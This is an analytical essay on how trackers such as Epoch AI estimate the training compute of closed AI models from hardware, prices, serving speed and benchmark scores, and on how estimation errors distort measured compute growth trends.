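Epoch AI's argument rests mainly on OpenAI's incentives. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then improved the returns to extra post-training so much that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match a model with $200 million of pre-training. Post-training a model of GPT-4.5's size would have required more experiments, data and time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI therefore thinks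 OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

This explains why OpenAI might have used less compute, but it doesn't measure how much it used. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data. Its $200 million figure for GPT-4.5 is also hard to reconcile with a footnote in the same article, where it expects the cost to be slightly below Grok 4's roughly $500 million. The middle values for GPT-4.5's cluster size, training duration and rental price give about $390 million.

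If GPT-5's base model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, and post-training took the same amount, the total would be 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be less than half the current estimate for GPT-4.5, but well above the earlier estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵. The ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 is therefore fairly secure only if the evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster is right.

The ranking of GPT-4.5 above GPT-5 also depends on counting only final training runs. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, adding GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-5's total would also reverse the ranking.

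Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's finding as one about pre-training compute, which is a safer claim because it leaves open how much reinforcement learning made up the difference. The article adds that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the earlier trend. GPT-5's total was almost certainly far below that.

### Models released in 2026

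The leading closed models of 2026 have no comparable published estimates. Epoch AI's table of notable models has no entries from that year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

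OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a short item on a Chinese gaming site. If those are GB200s with a dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s each, a 90-day run at 21% to 40% utilization would use between 4 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A 45-day run at 21% would use 2 × 10²⁶, about GPT-4.5's level, and a 180-day run at 40% would use 1.6 × 10²⁷. The chip count alone therefore makes it likely, but not certain, that GPT-6 used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted.

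Estimates of a whole company's computing capacity are easier to find, but assigning all of it to one model would greatly overstate that model's training compute. Final training runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. A model that took 1% of that would cost about as much as Grok 4, and one that took 10% would cost ten times as much. Companies also don't always use all the capacity they own. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

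### Prices and serving speed

A closed model's price and the speed at which it generates text are public. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow notes that Epoch AI has used both to approximate model size.

The price of a model's tokens puts an upper limit on its active parameters, because processing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter and a developer is unlikely to sell tokens below cost for long. GPT-4.5 launched at $75 per million input tokens. At $2 per H100-hour, $75 pays for 37.5 hours, which at 40% of the 16-bit peak is enough to process a million tokens with a model of 27 trillion active parameters. The true number is surely far lower, so the limit is almost useless. To get a realistic size, the estimator has to guess the profit margin, which is difficult because a developer short of chips may set a high price just to limit demand.

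Serving speed can give a tighter limit. To produce each token, the chips must read at least the active parameters from memory. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes per second. If they produce 100 tokens per second for one user, they can read at most 270 billion bytes per token, or 270 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers. But outsiders rarely know how many chips serve a model, and with 16 chips the limit would double. Some developers also let a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check in a single pass, which makes the large model look smaller than it is.

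Little can be inferred about the amount of training data from a model's price or speed. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 40 trillion. Developers of open models have used token counts across that whole range. A cheap, fast model may have been trained for unusually long and so have used more compute than expected for its size.

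### Publishing a rough figure or leaving the field blank

Epoch AI publishes figures even when they come from leaks or partial information, and marks Speculative models with a small question mark on its graph. The main reason to include them is that the undisclosed models include many of the largest, so a table without them would make frontier training runs look smaller than they are. An error of a factor of three is tolerable when the models in the table differ by factors of billions. Critics can also correct a calculation once it is published, as with the conflict between Grok 4's chip-hours and its compute.

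The case for leaving the field blank is that other people reuse the number without saying it is uncertain. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, and cites Epoch AI's 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 as the largest so far. If that estimate were too low by a factor of two, xAI would have reached the threshold before the question opened. Lee's calculation that one data centre could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month likewise depends on the leaked details about GPT-4. Rough figures are also used to estimate compute for other models. The estimates for Grok 3 and Grok 4 draw on the one for Grok 2, so they look like separate evidence when they aren't.

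Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP includes several without a compute estimate, among them OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o1 and video generator Sora, because Epoch AI believes they exceed the threshold but can't estimate by how much. Placing a model above the threshold still requires good evidence. For GPT-4.1, Epoch AI cites better performance than GPT-4.5 and the hardware OpenAI had available, but Epoch AI also argues in its analysis of GPT-5 that a better model can take less compute. For Sora, it cites better results than Meta's Movie Gen, which is listed at slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's newer table has Movie Gen Video at 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which weakens the comparison. Its spending analysis gives a later version, Sora Turbo, a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which extends tenfold either side of the threshold.

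An estimate is worth publishing when the estimator has evidence about the training run itself, such as a chip count or a duration, and can give a range. GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 meet that standard. If the only evidence is that a model performs well and its developer owns many chips, it is more accurate to leave the entry blank and briefly explain why. Epoch AI could also list the previous value and the date of the change next to each revised figure, so that anyone who had used the old GPT-4.5 value of 6.4 × 10²⁵ would know to redo their calculation.

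## Closed models estimated from benchmark scores

Anyone with access to a closed model can run benchmarks on it, even when the developer discloses nothing about chips, budget or data. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so database compilers can estimate a closed model's compute from the amount that better-documented models needed to reach the same score. A high score alone doesn't show whether the model was trained with a lot of compute or used compute efficiently.

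### Epoch AI's procedure

Epoch AI collects scores on many benchmarks for closed models and for reference models whose training compute it already knows. The reference models are mostly open ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of training compute, then reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. Each benchmark gives one estimate, and the final figure is the median.

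The S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to compute comes from *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The study covered 11 model architectures in 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute, and found that overall performance rose fairly smoothly along such a curve. It used the curve to predict scores from compute, which is easier than estimating compute from scores.

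Because training methods improve, Epoch AI limited the reference models for its 2024 estimates to those that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family. It checked the method on models of known compute that it had held back. Where it had other evidence, it combined it with the benchmark scores. For example, its estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra also uses hardware details.

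A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to average them on a logarithmic scale, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the estimate from benchmark scores is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.42 orders of magnitude, and the estimate from chip-hours is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The combined estimate is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, closer to the more precise of the two, and its 90% interval extends a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

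Seven training compute figures on Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP appear to come from benchmark scores alone. Epoch AI says this separately for the two Claude models and seems to give one shared explanation for the other five.

| Model | Released | Estimate from scores | Figure in Epoch AI's later table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
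| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4-Plus | August 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

In early 2025, Epoch AI considered compute estimates based on benchmark scores too speculative for its database, and added 11 of them only for an analysis of compute trends in China and elsewhere. Its later table, which covers models up to June 2026, lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but leaves their compute blank.

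### Reading one score backwards

The calculation is easiest with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Log-odds are zero at a score of 50%, and using them turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. Suppose log-odds rise by 1.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, and models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP score 50% on average.

| Training compute | Expected score |
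|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 8% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 23% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 50% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 77% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 92% |

A closed model scores 70%, so the log-odds of its score are ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Dividing by 1.2 puts its estimated training compute 0.71 orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP, at 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real models don't lie exactly on the curve. If their log-odds scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5, the compute estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.42 orders of magnitude. The 90% interval extends nearly a factor of 5 in each direction, from 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This interval leaves out any error in the curve itself, which would make it wider.

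Some real curves are much flatter than the one in the example, which rises by almost 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute around its middle. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase above 10²⁴ FLOP. Near a score of 50%, a rise of 12 points is about 0.48 in log-odds. With the same scatter, one score would determine the compute only to within a factor of about 50.

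GPT-4o scored 49% on this benchmark. The table below applies the slope of 12 points to one reference model at a time.

| Reference model | Its compute | Its score | Implied compute of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 4.5 × 10²⁶ |

The highest result is more than 100 times the lowest. A curve fitted to many models averages out some of these differences, but its position still depends on which models the tracker includes. Epoch AI's efficiency rule would exclude GPT-4, which performed much worse relative to its compute than the Llama 3 models.

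### Scores near 0% and 100%

The curve flattens at both ends, so a small difference in score there corresponds to a large difference in compute. The table shows how much a score error of one percentage point in either direction would change the compute estimate in the example.

| Score range | Ratio of highest to lowest compute |
|---|---|
| 49% to 51% | 1.2 |
| 79% to 81% | 1.3 |
| 89% to 91% | 1.5 |
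| 94% to 96% | 2.3 |
| 97% to 99% | 8.6 |

A few answer-key errors or lucky guesses can easily change a benchmark score by a percentage point. This hardly affects a compute estimate based on a score of 50%, but it makes one based on a score of 98% nearly useless. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so it can support a lower limit on compute but no upper limit.

Low scores cause the same problem. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so the curve is flat around that level. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little or no better than chance on GPQA Diamond. Some do worse because they misunderstand the question format. Mistral 7B scored only 14%, which doesn't correspond to any amount of compute on a curve that starts at 25%.

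A tracker therefore needs benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the closed model. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between precision and range. If the questions are about equally difficult, the benchmark distinguishes well between models in a narrow range of ability. A mixture of difficulties covers a wider range, but with fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

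### Adding more benchmarks

If the errors from different benchmarks were independent, averaging ten of them would reduce the 90% interval in the example from a factor of nearly 5 to 1.6. In practice they are correlated, because a developer with unusually good data or training methods tends to do better than the curve predicts on every test. For k benchmarks whose errors each have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with one another, the standard deviation of the average is:

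σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k)

With a correlation of 0.5, ten benchmarks give an interval of a factor of 3.2, no better than two independent benchmarks. Hundreds more would only narrow it to 3.1. Epoch AI takes the median, which reduces the effect of one or two odd results but doesn't remove an error that all the benchmarks share.

Another difficulty is that developers often test their models on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the overlaps between benchmarks to put models on one capability scale, without assuming any relationship between performance and training compute. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this approach, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports 264 models with an index score. A tracker could fit a single curve of this index against compute. This would use more scores but would still overestimate the compute used to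 train an efficient model. Epoch AI also acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies a model's capabilities.

### The test with known models

Epoch AI's held-back test shows how large the remaining error can be. The last three rows are for the Llama 3 family, which Epoch AI held back together.

| Model held back | Known compute | Estimate from scores | Estimate ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
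| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 family, 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²³ | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 family, 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family, 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 |

These errors have a standard deviation of about 0.36 orders of magnitude, or a 90% interval of roughly a factor of 4. Five of the seven estimates are too high, but with so few models that could be chance.

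The test was also easier than estimating a closed model's compute. Its models were all open, came out within about five months of each other, and used no more than 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4.5 was newer, and its benchmark-based estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP was higher than the compute of the largest reference model, so it relied on extending the curve past the data. Epoch AI's most recent figure for GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 5.9 times as high. That figure is probably more accurate because Epoch AI also had evidence about the training cluster, but it is still an estimate.

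### Errors in the reference models' compute

The tracker fits the curve to compute figures that may themselves be wrong. Random errors in them spread the points out horizontally, which makes the fitted line flatter than the true one. The slope shrinks by the factor:

true variance ÷ (true variance + error variance)

Both variances refer to the logarithm of the reference models' compute. In Epoch AI's test, the six distinct models had a standard deviation of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. If each figure had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.29, as the Confident label implies, the factor would be 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.084), or 0.81, and the slope of 1.2 in the example would fall to 0.97.

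When the tracker reads compute off a line that is too flat, it exaggerates how far each closed model's compute is from that of the average reference model. A model that used ten times the average would appear to have used 17 times the average, and one that used a tenth would appear to have used a seventeenth. Since the closed models of greatest interest usually used more compute than the average reference model, this error tends to overstate their compute.

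The effect is small for well-documented open models. With errors of about 10%, the estimate for the same closed model would be only 1% too high. The flattening becomes a concern if a tracker adds reference models such as GPT-4, whose compute is only roughly estimated. Fitting log compute as a function of score would avoid having to invert the fitted line, but scatter in the scores would pull every estimate towards the average.

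An error shared by all the reference models shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope, so every inferred figure is wrong by the same factor. If leaving out attention made each reference figure 10% too low, the closed models' figures would also be 10% too low. Similarly, if the reference figures leave out reinforcement learning, the curve can't add it for closed models. Comparisons between reference and closed models would still be fair on this point, but adding a benchmark-based figure to one based on chip-hours could mix two definitions of training compute.

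### More efficient training

A closed model with better training methods than the reference models needs less compute to reach the same score, so the curve overstates its compute. If the compute required for a given score falls by a factor of g each year, and the closed model is t years newer than the reference models, the estimate is too high by a factor of gᵗ.

Nobody has a reliable value for g. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) modelled image recognition accuracy as a function of compute, data and year, and found that the compute required halved every nine months, a factor of 2.5 a year. The 95% interval of 4 to 25 months corresponds to a factor between 8 and 1.4 a year. For language models, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a factor of 60. One reader objected that the detailed results showed the method to be unreliable,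 while another thought they only made the exact number uncertain.

| How much newer the closed model is | Overestimate if g is 2.5 | Overestimate if g is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 60 times |

The choice of target may explain part of the disagreement about g. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that an earlier estimate for image recognition could change by a factor of about ten depending on the target accuracy. Old methods might need enormous compute to reach a difficult target, so new methods look far more efficient when the target is difficult than when it is easy.

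Recent models suggest that a curve fitted to older models can give badly wrong compute estimates. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.0 on the Capabilities Index, and V3.2, released a year later, scores 146.6. Epoch AI lists V3 at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and V3.2 at 4.2 × 10²⁴ in the same table, an increase of only 27%. Grok 4 scores 147.1, almost the same as V3.2, at 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using Grok 4 as the reference would overestimate V3.2's compute by a factor of about 120.

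The same table now has a speculative figure of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, and it lists GPT-4.5 at nearly six times as much. GPT-5 has the higher index score, 150.0 compared with 137.6. An estimate from scores would therefore have given GPT-5 more compute than GPT-4.5, whereas Epoch AI had concluded from OpenAI's incentives and resources that GPT-5 used less.

A model's age doesn't account for all the differences in efficiency. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that DeepMind's Gopher matches two later families of open models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the HellaSwag test with roughly a tenth of the compute. Gopher's paper contains no obvious invention that would explain this. Among newer models, Llama 3-70B and Google's Gemma 2 27B came out two months apart and have nearly equal index scores, but Epoch AI lists Llama as using 3.8 times as much compute.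 Adding the release date to the curve, as Erdil and Besiroglu did, would therefore correct only part of the error.

Epoch AI dealt with the problem partly by leaving some models without estimates. It gave no figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others, so its benchmark scores would have led to an overestimate of its compute. GPT-4.5 apparently did get a benchmark-based estimate, though it came out in February 2025, the same month as a version of Gemini 2.0 Pro.

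For closed models older than the reference models, the estimate is too low instead. GPT-4 Turbo came out about seven months before the typical model in Epoch AI's test. If g is 2.5 and OpenAI was no more efficient than other developers at the time, the estimate for GPT-4 Turbo is too low by a factor of 1.7. But Epoch AI assumed that leading closed models were likely to be more efficient than the Llama 3 family, which would offset some or all of the error.

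### Distillation, reasoning and contaminated tests

Some ways of raising a score add little or nothing to a model's recorded training compute:

- **Distillation.** Google trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate Gemini 1.5 Pro. An August 2024 version of Flash scored 50% on GPQA Diamond, above the 45% of the first version of Pro. Reading compute from those scores would make the student look larger than its teacher. Epoch AI noted that Flash's compute implicitly includes Pro's and left the field blank.
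- **Further post-training.** DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 raised its index score from 133.0 to 137.1, but Epoch AI lists both versions at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45% and 58% on GPQA Diamond. At 12 points per tenfold increase, the second would seem to have used 12 times as much compute as the first.
- **Reasoning before answering.** A reasoning model can improve its answers by generating more text when someone uses it, after training has ended. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 81% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, while o1-preview scored 68%. Scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute on this benchmark, so o1-mini would appear to have used about six times as much. Epoch AI believes that o1 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP and o1-mini took less.
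- **Contamination.** If the training data included the test questions, a model can score well by remembering the answers. A median over many benchmarks helps when this affects only a few of them.

Epoch AI doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models. This excludes most leading models released since 2025, so benchmark-based estimates are least usable for the period in which developers have disclosed the least. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its index accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared and developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, so a curve from before that change can't simply be corrected with the older rate of improvement.

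### Using the figures to study benchmark scores

Including compute estimates derived from benchmark scores in a study of how scores depend on compute makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Suppose 20 models of known compute scatter around a curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. If someone adds 11 closed models whose compute was estimated from that curve, all 11 lie exactly on it. The standard deviation falls to 0.40, although the added models provide no new information about compute.

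Comparisons of efficiency have the same flaw. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's training compute by assuming that the model resembled models like Meta's. The estimate therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI and Meta used compute equally well, even though GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B have similar scores and the same compute figure, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI left the compute of GPT-4o and other closed models blank in its comparison of accuracy and compute. It advises users to filter out benchmark-based figures. Users who do so also have to check for records with several labels, because some figures, such as Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, depend only partly on benchmark scores.

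The filter may still miss figures that rely on another model's benchmark-based estimate. Epoch AI based its estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 partly on a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newest figure for GPT-4.5, 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is exactly ten times the one for GPT-4o. It could come from multiplying that benchmark-based estimate by ten, or from evidence about the cluster. To find such cases, users have to read the notes on each calculation as well as the method label.

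## How estimation errors affect growth rates

Researchers calculate how fast training compute is growing by fitting a line to the figures in the database. A single figure that is wrong by a factor of two barely moves that line, but a smaller error that grows from year to year can move it noticeably, even if nobody would spot the error in any one record.

### The trend line

The line relates the logarithm of each model's compute to its release date:

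log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date

The slope, b, is the number of orders of magnitude by which compute grows each year. The yearly multiple is 10ᵇ, and the doubling time in months is 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ b, or about 3.61 ÷ b. A slope of 0.70 means compute grows 5.0 times a year and doubles every 5.2 months.

Ordinary regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points (the residuals). Its slope is:

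b = Σ (date − mean date) × log₁₀(compute) ÷ Σ (date − mean date)²

An error in a record changes the slope more the further the record's date is from the mean, so errors in the middle of the period have almost no effect. For example, if 40 models are released evenly over five years and compute grows 5.0 times a year, recording the last model at twice its true compute raises the estimated growth to 5.1 times a year. If the tracker makes the same error for all eight models from the last year, the estimate rises to 5.7 times a year.

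Estimation errors affect a growth rate far more when it is based on only two models. In its 2024 update on compute trends, Epoch AI calculated that growth of 4 times a year from GPT-3 would lead to about 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4, and growth of 5 times a year to about 3 × 10²⁵. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, implies growth of 4.5 times a year. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the true rate could be as low as 3.5 or as high as 5.8 times a year.

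### Errors unrelated to the release date

Suppose each recorded figure is the true figure times a random factor, and this factor is as likely to be too high for early models as for late ones. The errors then tilt the line upwards as often as downwards, so the slope is right on average. They only make it less certain. The standard error of the slope is:

√(σ² + τ²) ÷ (s × √n)

Here σ is the real scatter of models around the trend, τ is the standard deviation of the estimation errors, s is the standard deviation of the release dates in years, and n is the number of models. For notable models, the real scatter is about 1.8 orders of magnitude. The Confident label implies errors with a standard deviation of 0.29, which raise the total scatter to 1.82 and widen the interval by about 1%.

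The growth rate comes from the slope of a line fitted to training compute against release date. Errors in the variable on the horizontal axis flatten the line, but trackers usually know release dates well. If the dates had errors with a standard deviation of three months, the slope for notable models since 2010 would be only about 0.6% too low. When compute is instead estimated from benchmark scores, the reference models' compute is on the horizontal axis, so errors in it flatten the curve.

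### Errors that change over time

An overestimate by a constant factor leaves the slope unchanged, but a growing one adds its own growth to the slope. Suppose a tracker's figures are right on average at the start of a five-year period and twice too high at the end, with the error growing steadily in between. This adds log₁₀(2) ÷ 5, or 0.060 orders of magnitude a year. True growth of 5.0 times a year then looks like:

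5.0 × 2^(1/5) = 5.7 times a year

The doubling time falls from 5.2 to 4.8 months.

Several of the errors that affect single estimates could change over time in this way. The table shows how each would change the estimated growth rate if true growth were 5.0 times a year and the error developed steadily over five years. The error sizes are hypothetical.

| Change over five years | Estimated growth |
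|---|---|
| The tracker always assumes 40% utilization, but the true value falls from 40% to 20% | 5.7 times a year |
| The same, but only half of the records are based on chip-hours | 5.4 times a year |
| A method that always gives twice the true compute goes from none of the records to half of them | 5.4 times a year |
| Reinforcement learning that the tracker doesn't count goes from nothing to 30% of compute | 4.7 times a year |

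In the third row, the method's error stays constant, and the trend is wrong only because the tracker uses the method more often. This is a realistic concern, since trackers have had to rely increasingly on indirect evidence. The error in the last row would push the trend the other way, so some of the errors may cancel, but nobody has measured the net effect.

Changing a definition can have a similar effect if it mostly affects models from one period. The 2024 update includes a trend for frontier models, which Epoch AI defined as those among the ten largest by compute at release. Its analysts left out the 2017 Go programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into self-play. When the analysts fitted a line that could bend once, compute grew 4.2 times a year after the bend in early 2018. Including the two programs lowered this to 3.3. With a single straight line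 from 2010, growth was 5.3 times a year either way, because the two programs came out near the middle of the full period. But they came out just before the bend, so they raised the starting point of the recent trend. Epoch AI now gives much lower figures for both programs, so including them would no longer distort the trend in this way.

### Three estimates for notable models

Sevilla and colleagues fitted their 2022 trend to 98 models released since 2010. They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, in which they drew 98 records at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, and refitted the line 1,000 times. In each round they also applied their random factors of ½ to 2, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale so that a figure was equally likely to rise or fall by a given ratio. The median doubling time was 5.6 months, and the middle 95% of the results ran from 5.0 to 6.2 months.

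For the 2024 update, Epoch AI used 333 models released up to May 2024. It used a bootstrap again but doesn't mention random factors. For its current page on the growth of training compute, Epoch AI used 428 models, the newest from September 2025, and calculated the interval directly from the standard error of the slope.

| Analysis | Models | Yearly growth | Interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
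| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 98 | 4.4 times | 3.8 to 5.3 (95%) | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 333 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 (90%) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, current page | 428 | 4.7 times | 4.3 to 5.2 (90%) | 5.4 months |

The three results agree within their intervals, but they aren't independent, because the later datasets grew out of the first. An error shared by many of the old figures would affect all three results. The 2024 update also estimated growth since February 2022 alone at 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. The interval is wide because models scatter as much around the trend over two years as over fourteen.

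The headline on the current page still gives 4.4 times a year, although the fit below it gives 4.7. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, but the headline may be older than the fit. Both are within the interval, but over 15 years they lead to totals that differ by a factor of 2.7. The 4.7 figure is better to cite, along with its interval, because the two at least come from the same dataset.

Epoch AI states that this result assumes its compute estimates are unbiased and that noise in them doesn't substantially change the findings. The second assumption is safe for notable models, but the first is much harder to defend. The interval from 4.3 to 5.2 reflects only the scatter of the points around the line. If the average error could also drift in either direction, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two per decade, the interval would run from 4.0 to 5.5, and collecting more models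 could not reduce the part caused by drift.

The newest figure for language models comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026. Training compute for frontier language models (the five largest at any time) has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, and has doubled every 5.2 months. The evidence is older than the update, since the largest known training run is still Grok 4's from July 2025.

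This trend is also more exposed to shared errors than the one for notable models. The figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4, two of its highest and latest points, both depend on the estimate for Grok 2. If that estimate is too high, the trend line is too high at its late end, where errors affect the growth rate most.

### How much of the scatter is estimation error

In its 2024 update, Epoch AI measured how far models lie from the trend line by repeatedly fitting the line to 90% of the data and calculating the squared errors on the other 10%. The mean squared error was 3.27 for notable models and 0.74 for frontier models.

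The update doesn't state whether these numbers are in orders of magnitude or natural logarithms, which we need to know to compare them with the confidence levels. The interval for the growth rate shows that they are in orders of magnitude. Before rounding, it runs from 3.67 to 4.62 times a year, which is about 0.05 either side of the slope and corresponds to a standard error of 0.030. With 333 models and a standard deviation of about 3.3 years in their release dates, the scatter must be about 0.030 × 3.3 × √333, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, and the square of that is close to 3.27. If 3.27 were in natural logarithms, the scatter would be only 0.79 orders of magnitude, and the interval would be less than half as wide.

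The standard deviations implied by the confidence levels can then be squared and compared with the total.

| Confidence level of all records | Error variance | Share of 3.27 (notable models) | Share of 0.74 (frontier models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.084 | 3% | 11% |
| Likely | 0.37 | 11% | 50% |
| Speculative | 0.82 | 25% | 111% |

Most of the variation in training compute among notable models is real. In October 2018 Google released BERT-Large, a language model trained with 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A month later the University of Hyderabad published one trained with 2.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 140,000 times less. That difference is far larger than any plausible estimation error.

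Frontier models are much more alike, so errors could account for a large part of their scatter around the trend. They can't all have independent errors as large as the Speculative label allows, because those errors alone would produce more scatter than there is. Either the label overstates the error for these models, or their recorded figures are closer to the trend than their true values are.

Estimation may make models appear to follow the growth trend more closely than they do. An estimator who doesn't know a model's training time or number of tokens usually fills in a value typical of similar models. If the model was unusual, its recorded compute will be nearer the trend line than its true compute. Reviewers who question figures that look out of place for their year have the same effect.

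### What adding noise achieves

Errors that are independent of both the date and the true figure are already part of the residuals, so an interval calculated from the residuals, or from a bootstrap of the records, accounts for them. If the errors in the figures for the 333 notable models were as large as the Likely label implies, correcting every figure would reduce the mean squared error from 3.27 to 2.90 and narrow the interval by 6%. For frontier models, the interval would narrow by 29%.

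The random factors that Sevilla and colleagues added therefore counted the same kind of error twice. This had little effect, because a factor between ½ and 2 has a variance of only 0.03 on the logarithmic scale. Adding that to a mean squared error of 3.27 would widen the interval by about half a percent. Double counting could matter more for frontier models, where adding noise at the Speculative level would widen the interval by 45% even though the true uncertainty had not changed.

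Simulated noise is useful where the residuals don't contain the error:

- **Typical values.** If the estimator filled gaps with typical values, the records scatter too little. Drawing a random value for each missing input restores the scatter.
- **Shared errors.** The analyst can draw one utilization error per round and apply it to every hardware-based figure, or draw a rate at which the error grows with time. The residuals can't reveal a steady drift, because the fitted line absorbs it.
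- **Selection by compute.** If the sample contains only the ten largest models at any time, an error can move a model into or out of it. The analyst then has to add the noise first and choose the ten models again in each round.

The 2022 procedure drew a separate factor for each record and centred every factor on one, so it tested how precise the growth rate was but not whether the rate was biased.

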